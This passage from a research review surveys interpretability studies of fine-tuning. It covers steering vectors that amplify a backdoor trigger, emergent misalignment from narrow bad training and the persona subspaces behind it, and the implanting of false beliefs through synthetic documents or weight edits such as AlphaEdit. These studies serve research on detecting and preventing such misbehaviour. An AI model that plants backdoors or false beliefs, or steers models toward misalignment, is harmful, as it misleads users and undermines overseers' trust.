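Suppose a prompt has nine ordinary tokens and a trigger, all with an attention score of 0, so each gets 10% of the attention. If $r$ adds 4 to the trigger's score and nothing to the others, the trigger's share rises to 86%. If the trigger's value vector pushes the model toward risky choices, the model now makes them. In a prompt with ten ordinary tokens and no trigger, adding $r$ changes nothing.

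Wang and colleagues have some preliminary evidence for this explanation. When they replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with the original model's in all the later layers, the trigger stopped working. But steering doesn't always depend on attention scores. Cheng and colleagues kept all the scores at their unsteered values, and the effect weakened by only 8.83%.

The LoRA model and the steered model both followed the trigger, but when asked whether they had a backdoor, both did worse than the original model. Because LoRA failed too, we can't tell from this result whether some kinds of out-of-context reasoning require more than a steering vector.

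### Models that describe their own training

Some fine-tuned models can describe the behavior they have learned, even though no training example described it. Researchers call this behavioral self-awareness. The term refers only to giving correct descriptions and doesn't imply consciousness.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained models to make risky economic decisions, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model tries to get another player to say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as self-aware.

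| Training | Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky decisions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

A rank-1 LoRA in one matrix can write along only one direction, so finding a single direction there is unsurprising. It is more informative that writing along it at a fixed strength did nearly as well as varying the strength with the input.

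Whether this counts as "self-awareness" is less clear. A vector that made words about risk more likely would produce the right answer to one of the questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", without any knowledge of the training. The readable risk and safety directions that Wang and colleagues found make this quite plausible.

There also seems to be no general self-awareness vector, since vectors from one task failed to transfer to the other. With vectors from the risk task, the model gave self-aware answers about code only 18% to 22% of the time. With vectors from the code task, it gave self-aware answers about risk only 10% to 11% of the time. The cosines between the two sets were also low, from −0.27 to 0.19, though that alone would prove little because different directions can have the same effect.

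### Traces on unrelated text

LoRA adds its usual direction even to a passage about Nelson, which suggests a way to find out what someone has trained a model on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried this on 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as accepting a false fact, giving bad advice, preferring cats or playing a word-guessing game.

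The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used the model itself to translate each average into words. For a model trained on false claims about baking, the words included "culinary". At the token position with the most relevant words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were related to the training, depending on the model. When the researchers steered the fine-tuned model with the average difference, its answers to unrelated requests resembled the training data.

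Minder and colleagues also built an AI agent to guess the purpose of the training. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it had the translated words and samples of steered text and could ask the models five questions. An agent that could only talk to the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push toward baking improves the predictions, and nothing in the data penalizes that push on other topics. To test this, the researchers took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average shift and replaced it with the original model's value. All three models became worse at predicting the training documents. Qwen and Llama also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as we would expect if the push had been hurting those predictions. Gemma became slightly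 worse at predicting web text, but replacing other directions did similar damage.

LoRA's low rank doesn't explain the traces, because full fine-tuning left slightly stronger ones.

### Does narrow data make fine-tuning look simpler?

Narrow training data makes the constant part of the change easier to see. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even one web sample for every ten documents made this trace much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average, the score for naming only the broad topic. The researchers found no clear trace when they compared three chat models with the versions from before chat training, which uses far more varied data.

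Some of this reduction came from weaker learning. In Llama, mixing also lowered the score for accepting the false fact. That score fell much less in Qwen and Gemma, so those models could learn the fact without such a strong push on unrelated text.

But a change that stops appearing on unrelated text may still be simple. Training on mixed data favors switching the change off when the topic is irrelevant, and even a rank-1 LoRA can do that by varying how strongly it adds its vector. One could test this directly by training single-layer LoRAs on mixed data and checking whether the vectors they add on relevant text are still parallel.

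*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) studied full fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The fine-tuned model's activations kept a cosine of at least 0.96 with the original ones. A cosine of 0.96 can still reflect a sizeable change, since a shift at right angles to the original activation and 29% as long would produce it.

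Chopra also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. On the inference task, similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.557 when measured by these features. On three of the tasks, the leading direction at layer 7 accounted for 68% to 79% of the variation in the internal shift, compared with only 17% to 33% for the leading direction at layer 22.

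Chopra subtracted the average shift, which is the part a fixed steering vector could reproduce, before looking for these directions. The percentages therefore describe only the variation around that average, and we can't conclude from them that fine-tuning is simple in early layers and complicated in late ones. Even a fixed vector added in an early layer could produce a varied shift by layer 22, because the layers in between would process it differently for each token.

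Evidence from reasoning tasks is mixed. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors on mathematics problems, which are more varied than documents about one false fact. The vectors came close to the performance of full training and also transferred to other models from the same family. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a LoRA that recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a 32-billion-weight model, but steering with directions extracted from it was inconclusive. The effects became noticeable only when the vectors were more than 50 times the normal size of the activations, and at that size the model often backtracked in its reasoning. One explanation is that the LoRA needed to vary its strength with the input, so a constant vector could not reproduce its effect.

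Minder and colleagues also retrained their bad-advice models with ordinary conversations mixed in. The traces weakened but didn't disappear, and the models still gave harmful answers to questions outside the training subject. The subject of the bad advice (finance, medicine or sports) affected how often they did so much more than the addition of ordinary conversations did.

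## Harmful behavior that spreads from narrow training

Minder and colleagues' bad-advice models show what researchers call emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

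One explanation is that models learn personas, or types of people, from the text they train on. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), training on wrong answers in one narrow area can bring out a careless or misleading persona everywhere. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after such training. They found a "misaligned persona" feature. Steering toward it strengthened the bad behavior, and steering away from it weakened the behavior.

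They found that feature by examining models that were already misaligned, so the training may have created it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a persona in the model before fine-tuning it.

### Finding the subspace before fine-tuning

Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide. The model first answered a question under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran the model over that answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as reckless and harmful, and once after one describing the writer as careful and helpful. The answer was identical both times, so subtracting one set of average activations from the other left only the effect of the description.

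Nadaf did this with 12 questions each in medicine, finance, sports and code. Nadaf took the difference at 24 middle layers, which gave 288 vectors per subject, and kept the four directions that best summarized them. These directions and their combinations form a four-dimensional subspace.

To compare two subjects, write each one's four directions as the columns of a matrix, $U_a$ and $U_b$, with the columns at right angles and of length one. The overlap is

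$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert^2$$

The overlap between two subspaces is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, divided by four. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, which is 657 times the 0.0008 expected for two random subspaces.

That multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because the instructions shared a sentence template, which would produce some overlap by itself, and contrasts in writing style (such as formal against casual) overlapped even more, at 0.801. About 82% of the persona subspace common to the four subjects lay outside the corresponding style subspace. This is more informative than the multiple because it shows that the persona subspace reflects more than tone.

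For the experiments, Nadaf extracted a subspace of this kind at each of three middle layers and saved it before training any model.

### Removing the subspace and adding it

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice, projecting the subspace out of the activations on every training pass. If $Q$ holds the subspace's directions at one layer, the projection is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - QQ^\top h$$

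The projection also blocks gradients from flowing back through those directions, so changing them at that layer doesn't lower the training loss. Nadaf removed the projection before testing. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

The table shows this experiment and two others that removed the subspace in a different way. Each row has its own baseline because the models or training recipes differed slightly.

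| What Nadaf projected, and when | Nothing removed | Persona subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Weight gradients, throughout training | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not tested |
| Activations, after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

In the first experiment, none of the 2,100 answers counted as misaligned. After a second pass over the training data, 0.02% did, compared with 25.3% after ordinary training. The persona subspace partly overlaps a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character, but the misalignment rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf left that direction alone.

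The random control is weaker than it looks because a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length, while the persona subspace contains considerably more. Removing the persona subspace therefore disturbs the model more than removing a random one. Nadaf acknowledges that a fairer control would remove a different subspace that the model uses just as heavily.

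In the opposite test, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to the untouched model's activations. At five increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Almost all the answers remained coherent, and a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths. At higher strengths, the measured rate fell because few answers were coherent enough to count.

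Nadaf built the direction by contrasting harmful writers with helpful ones, so adding it was likely to have this effect. The result of removing it is more surprising. The effects of fine-tuning on financial advice apparently spread to other subjects through something the model already represented, and they didn't spread when that representation was unavailable during training.

### Reading in one direction, writing in others

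Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning changes the weights to write more strongly into the persona subspace, as the subspace's importance might suggest. In a LoRA update $\Delta W = BA$, the columns of $B$ determine which directions the update can write in, so at every training step Nadaf filtered out the part of $B$'s gradient that lay in the persona subspace. The model became just as misaligned (26.6%, against 26.7% without the filter) and learned the bad financial advice about equally well.

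For example, suppose the stream has two numbers, both initially 0, and the model behaves badly if the first is large late in the network. Fine-tuning makes an early layer add (0, 2), which leaves the first number at 0. The next layer, which fine-tuning didn't change, adds the second number to the first. The stream is now (2, 2), so the model behaves badly.

Filtering the (1, 0) direction out of the early update has no effect because the update has no component along it. Projecting the same direction out of the late activation changes (2, 2) to (0, 2). This prevents the bad behavior because the behavior depends on the first number, even though training introduced it through the second.

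We can also calculate which writing direction matters. Let $r$ be the direction that the late layers read, and let the matrix $J$ describe how a small early change $b$ alters the late activation. The movement along $r$ is then

$$r\cdot Jb = (J^\top r)\cdot b$$

So a filter on the early update should remove the component along $J^\top r$ instead of $r$. In the example, $J^\top r$ is (1, 1). Removing that component from (0, 2) leaves (−1, 1), which the next layer turns into (0, 1), without the bad behavior. Nadaf describes the equivalent calculation for a real model's weights but did not carry it out.

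Nadaf cites work by Soligo and colleagues that compared the direction a small LoRA wrote in with the direction that best separated misaligned from aligned activations. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.04, but it rose to 0.42 as the LoRA's effect passed through later layers.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that the LoRA update was concentrated along their misalignment direction at 3.7 times the chance level. Chance is one part in 5,120, so that direction accounted for only 0.07% of the update's squared size.

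Nadaf also tried blocking the directions that fine-tuning does use. Three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice had written heavily into a shared eight-dimensional subspace. An ordinary new fine-tune did 17% of its writing there, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking writes to this subspace during training lowered misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, so fine-tuning can evidently write this behavior into the weights in many ways. The block also made the model much less likely to portray a bad character when asked to.

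One weakness of the gradient experiment is that Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the stream, whereas the activation experiment trained more of the network. In another run, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the persona subspace, and 11.5% of answers were still misaligned. So training can write the behavior along the persona subspace, though it doesn't need to. Without a run restricted to a random subspace of the same size, we can't tell how special these directions are for writing the behavior.

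### Removing the behavior from a finished model

Projecting out the subspace while an already misaligned model was answering removed only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf suggests that the trained behavior may also arise through other routes, or that projecting at three layers may be too weak.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues cut misalignment from 17% to 0.25% in a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model by removing one direction at every layer. Removing it at only one layer left misalignment at 4%. However, they computed the direction from a misaligned model, while Nadaf's subspace came from the original model.

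Whether a direction comes from the fine-tuned model or the original may matter. In a model trained on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt removed a direction computed from the model's own misaligned and aligned answers, which reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a persona vector built in the original model without misaligned training data did not reduce it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned Llama model with an honesty vector from its aligned version only partly reduced misaligned answers, from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

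Another possibility is that the original model was not at zero in the subspace, which is where projection puts the fine-tuned model. If the original sits at −3, on the careful side, and fine-tuning moves it to 2, projection brings it to 0, less than halfway back. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that misaligned models had lost activity in some helpful features, and that restoring it could realign them. One could test this possibility by replacing the fine-tuned model's value in the subspace with the original's, as Minder and colleagues did for their average shifts.

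Nadaf also tried three weight edits, and none removed the disposition. But the tests are less conclusive than this suggests. They only compared the probabilities the model assigned to misaligned and aligned answers, and did not evaluate any text it generated.

One edit deleted the part of a finished LoRA update that wrote into the persona subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the update, so deleting it had little effect, as we would expect if training had written the behavior elsewhere. Another edit was meant to separate a general bad disposition from the ability to portray a bad character. Removing the supposed disposition from the weights reduced that ability at least as much as it reduced the disposition.

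The remaining edit changed six matrices of the untouched model so that they could no longer write into the subspace. Nadaf then added the persona direction to the activations, and misaligned answers became more probable at the same strength as before the edit. Adding the direction this way bypasses the edited matrices, so the result shows that later layers still respond to it. It doesn't show whether the edit would have stopped a fine-tune from making the model misaligned.

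All three edits removed the persona subspace's directions from the weights. Nadaf did not edit the eight-dimensional writing subspace after training, so an edit there, or one based on $J^\top r$, might still work.

More training, the other obvious remedy, can also appear to work better than it does. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign models and protect them against later bad training, but the protection depended on the length of the good answers. When lengths were matched, training on bad examples made the models misaligned again.

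### Steering vectors taken from misaligned models

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether adding a misaligned fine-tune's activation shift to the original model reproduces the fine-tune's behavior. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same coding requests, and averaged the difference in their activations. They then scaled up this average difference and added it to the original model's activations.

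The table shows the percentage of coherent, harmful answers to one of the two sets of harmful requests. It also shows how much unrequested code-related content those answers contained, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered | Code content, fine-tuned | Code content, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 44 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 40 | 2 |
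| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 40 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 33 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 50 | 8 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every model and on both sets of requests, though not for every kind of request. The steered answers also contained less stray code, but the code scores for the fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models are based on only a few harmful answers.

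Cao and colleagues conclude that steering with a vector can carry a greater safety risk than the fine-tuning the vector came from. But they didn't match the sizes of the two changes. Training determined how far fine-tuning shifted the activations, while the researchers chose how far to scale up the vector. In a separate test on the 27B model, the vector at its original size produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. Scaling it up produced many more, until the text became incoherent.

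So adding the average shift, at the size it had in the fine-tuned model, did not reproduce that model's behavior. This may be partly because the researchers added it at only a few layers. Averaging also removes any changes that vary with the prompt.

The difference in code content also suggests that the steered and fine-tuned models work differently internally. Adding the average shift made the training topic appear in unrelated answers in Minder and colleagues' experiments, but mostly did not do so here. One possible reason is that Minder and colleagues averaged over ordinary web text. On coding requests, both the original and the fine-tuned model already represent code, so subtracting one model's representations from the other's may cancel much of it.

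These tests also measured something a little different from Nadaf's, because Cao and colleagues asked directly for harmful help, and a model that had merely stopped refusing would score badly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this loss of refusal as separate from emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly on prompts that don't invite it. However, vectors from models trained on secure code did not produce comparable increases, so not just any disturbance would cause the effect.

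Drake and Eberstadt instead took the difference in means between a misaligned model's misaligned and aligned answers, the same kind of contrast used in the steering experiments in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). They tested the vector on open-ended questions that didn't ask for anything harmful. When added to related models without misaligned training, it produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random vector. In the ordinary chat model, it produced none in 800 answers, while a persona vector of the same length built inside that model produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time.

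A direction taken from a misaligned fine-tuned model doesn't always work in the original model. It may include components that only the fine-tuned model has learned to use, as Drake and Eberstadt suggest.

### Steering away can make things worse

Steering a model away from the persona during training can increase misalignment, even though projecting out the persona subspace during training prevented it. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering their activations away from the misalignment direction. Steering raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model and from 19% to 28% in the 32B model. The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size, and steering with random vectors of the same length caused no increase.

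Drake and Eberstadt think training compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the bad examples requires a value of 3 along the direction. If steering subtracts 2 during training, the weights have to supply 5. When the steering stops, the value is 5 and the model is worse than it would have been without steering. Preventative steering instead adds 2 during training, so the weights need to supply only 1.

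Projection, by contrast, sets the value along a direction to zero whatever the weights produce. Training can't compensate along that direction, though it may still do so along another. When Drake and Eberstadt used projection while training a LoRA on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction.

Nadaf concludes from these results that one intervention helped and the other backfired because they used different operations. The results don't quite establish this, because Drake and Eberstadt steered away during full fine-tuning on medical advice but projected during LoRA training on code. They applied projection to the fully fine-tuned medical model only after its training had finished. They themselves think the kind of training data matters. Settling the question would require running both operations during training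 with the same data and method.

Training can get around a penalty more easily than projection, which is a stricter constraint. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), penalizing features linked to misalignment suppressed misaligned behavior during one pass over the data, but the behavior gradually returned with more training. The researchers then found other features at the same layer that could also steer the model toward misalignment. Penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower.

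Even ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always use the persona. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32B chat model on insecure code, LoRA made 3.4% of its answers misaligned and moved its activations toward the persona direction on their main set of test texts. Full fine-tuning on the same data made only 0.3% of answers misaligned and moved the activations away from that direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA uses the existing persona as a shortcut because it has too little capacity to learn the coding habit separately. With bad medical advice, both methods made more than a fifth of the model's answers misaligned. LoRA and full fine-tuning can therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from steering.

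### How far the persona result goes

Nadaf tested one model, at one size, with one kind of fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model, and Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Nadaf also did not reproduce the original contrast between models trained on insecure code and models trained on the same code with an educational framing. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the educational models did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

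Researchers also disagree about whether different bad datasets lead to the same persona. Nadaf found that the internal shifts of the three advice-trained models were very similar, with a sharing score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates. But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model made a medical-advice model more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also found only partial overlap between directions from different datasets. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice may resemble one another more than they resemble a model trained on code.

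The most serious limitation is that projecting out the persona subspace during training eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. After ordinary training, Nadaf's model gave bad financial advice in 90% of its scored answers on that subject. With the projection, the rate was 0%, although Nadaf had required that it fall by no more than five percentage points.

The projection may have prevented the model from learning anything bad, which would explain why nothing spread. This is hard to judge because Nadaf scored bad financial advice and general misalignment on the same alignment scale, so anything that raised alignment everywhere would make both appear to fall. A harmless fine-tune kept its behavior under the same projection, but that is weak evidence that the projection lets the model learn, because a high alignment score counted as success there.

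Drake and Eberstadt's experiment is more encouraging, because they measured the narrow skill separately. When they projected out their direction, 8.0% of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control. The projection reduced the spread of bad behavior without removing much of the insecure coding.

Nadaf's model may also have learned the bad advice in a form that didn't show during the test. It was trained without the persona subspace, which was restored before the test, presumably with values close to those in the original, careful model. Those values could have overridden what the model had learned, much as the panic patients may have lost access to a lesson they learned while taking imipramine. Testing the same model with the projection still in place would show whether the bad advice returns and, if so, whether it spreads to other subjects.

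## False facts taught by documents or written into weights

A model that gives 450°F as the oven temperature for a cake (the usual figure is 350°F) may only have learned to repeat the number, or it may also use it when writing code for a smart oven and defend it when someone objects. Researchers mainly insert false facts like this by calculating a change to a few weight matrices or by fine-tuning the model on thousands of documents that treat the claim as true. Both methods change the weights, so comparing them mostly tests the effect of how the change is produced rather than where in the model it is made.

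### Writing a fact into a matrix

The best-known early method is ROME (Meng et al., 2022), which treats an MLP as a memory. The first part of the MLP computes a vector, the key $k$, from a sentence's subject, such as "cake". The down-projection $W$ turns this key into a value $Wk$, which carries facts about the subject.

To change a fact, the engineer finds a layer that strongly affects whether the model recalls it. A brief gradient-descent search, with the weights frozen, then finds a value $v$ that makes the model give the new answer. (So even this method involves a little training, though only of one vector.) Finally, the engineer changes $W$ so that the key retrieves $v$. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified version of the update:

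$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. Goldwaser and colleagues' formula for turning a prompt into a weight change has the same form. But the update also changes the output for any other key that is not at right angles to $k$. ROME's full formula reduces this side effect by taking into account the keys the model usually computes. MEMIT, a successor from 2023, spreads the change over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once.

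Suppose keys have only two numbers and the value is an oven temperature. The key for cake is (1, 1), the key for roast beef is (0, 1), and $W$ is (25, 325), which gives 350 for cake and 325 for beef. To get 450 for cake, the simplified formula adds (50, 50) to $W$, which also raises beef to 375.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, limits the directions that an edit can use. The engineer records the keys $K_0$ that the model computes on a large sample of ordinary text, then finds the directions in which those keys have practically no component. These directions form the null space, and a matrix $P$ projects onto it. The update has the form $\Delta P$. Since $PK_0 = 0$, it doesn't change the values for the sampled keys. AlphaEdit then chooses the $\Delta$ that minimizes

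$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the keys of the new facts, $K_1$, retrieve their new values, $V_1$. The second preserves previously edited facts, whose keys are $K_p$, and the third keeps the change small. In the example, if beef is in the sample, the edit can use only the first number. Ignoring the small effect of $\lambda$, it adds (100, 0), so cake becomes 450 and beef stays at 325.

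The protection covers only what the sample represents, and according to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), a null space estimated from a finite sample is only approximate. When Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 99.3% of the edited facts, but the score for leaving closely related facts unchanged fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000.

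### Teaching a fact through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs far more text. The recipe in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, that world's professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. A language model plans many kinds of documents set in this world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, then writes about 40,000 of them and revises each one. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train a LoRA on the mixture to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

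Each document starts with a short tag that the model reads but doesn't learn to produce. The tag and the web pages are meant to stop the fact from appearing in unrelated answers, the same problem that Minder and colleagues traced in narrowly trained models.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse at applying the claim elsewhere.

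It matters surprisingly little whether the documents look trustworthy. The researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and this weakened the effect only for the most implausible claims.

A different instruction did prevent the change. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began by telling it that the claim was false and that it must pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted on the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. What the model learned may have depended on the instruction being present.

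### Twenty-four claims and three methods

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims, in four classes of plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
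| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The last class is the least informative. The original model often favored these claims already, because it had no evidence against them. One item, the attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened.

The researchers put each claim into Llama 3.3 70B separately, using documents, AlphaEdit or a prompt. Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions of the prompt, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Prompting isn't direct editing as defined here, but like activation steering, it doesn't change the weights and has no effect once removed.

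The aim was to measure "belief depth", meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. "Belief" here describes only what a model does and computes.

Three tests measured generality, meaning how widely the model applied the false claim. The model had to complete a related task (such as programming a smart oven), answer questions about consequences (such as safety rules in a commercial bakery), and make rough estimates (such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment). A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

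Models given a false claim in a prompt or trained on documents asserting it usually applied the claim in all three tests, though less often when it was egregious. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly, often getting one aspect or consequence of a claim into the model without the rest.

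When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns, and document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade it. The claims that document-trained models gave up were again mainly egregious ones. The model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the error in a passage.

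This difference may depend more on where the false claim is located than on how deeply it is embedded. The prompted model had both the claim and an instruction to doubt it in its prompt, so it could discount the claim because of the instruction. A model trained on documents had no such claim in its prompt to discount.

Slocum and colleagues also gave a document-trained reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically before answering. This didn't consistently reduce the model's acceptance of the false claims. In one example, it wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F. The researchers caution that current models may not have learned to question what they know.

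Document training doesn't always carry over to tasks this well. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that models could recall a taught fact when asked directly but often failed to use it in the evaluations that mattered. Removing the tag and making the documents resemble the test gave better results. So even after fine-tuning, a model can answer direct questions about a fact without using it in its decisions.

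### What truth probes can tell us

Slocum and colleagues trained standard truth probes on 200 statements that put real things into the right or wrong category, for example by calling an airline a company. They then applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims. A claim passed only if the probe labeled the false answer true and the true answer false.

Facts taught through documents usually passed this probe, except for egregious claims. Prompted facts also passed, even though the models readily gave them up under challenge, so passing isn't good evidence of a lasting belief. When the researchers added the instruction to doubt, the probe's output moved back toward the truth, more so for prompted models than for document-trained ones. The probe seems to track what the model would answer in that context, which we can find out more directly by asking.

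In the stricter test, the researchers looked for any single direction that exposes the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

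These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They failed only on the most plausible claims taught through documents, where they missed all those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

A probe can classify an implanted claim as false even when the model treats it as true, because the probe may be detecting a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for anything the model treats as true, and the second is 1 for topics that the training documents described as surprising. Later layers use only the first. A true fact gives (1, 0), an ordinary falsehood gives (0, 0), and an implanted falsehood gives (1, 1). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first scores them 1, 0 and 0, so it groups the implanted falsehood with the ordinary one, even though the model still treats the implanted one as true.

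Something like this may have happened. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine one strict probe and found features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but also for how normal or conventional something is. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

The implanted true facts were supposed to control for such clues, because they came from the same kind of documents. But documents about true facts probably express less surprise, so the control may not have ruled out this clue. A better test would change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model goes back to 350°F.

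There is also no independent way to know which claims a model really believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether document training worked takes essentially the same methods as checking any other belief.

A newer internal measure gives a different result for prompted facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, estimated which words the middle layers of Qwen3 8B were making more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words were much stronger when the prompt contained a false claim than when there was no claim. A model that had learned a false claim from documents showed little of this increase for that claim, but did show it for other false claims.

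This agrees better with how the models behave when challenged. The original model seldom presents a prompted falsehood as its own knowledge, so the researchers measured its activations on answers that another model had written. Some of the signal could be a reaction to that text, but they found a similar pattern when the model read only the prompt.

### Did the weight edits get a fair test?

AlphaEdit requires a sentence with a subject, an old answer and a new one. To use it on a whole story, Slocum and colleagues turned each clause of the description into a separate edit. Short sentences lost their context, since "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Longer sentences tied the edit to their own phrasing, because AlphaEdit takes the key from the subject's last token, whose activation also reflects the words before it. The invented dictionary that Mazzawi and colleagues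 wrote into weights had a similar weakness.

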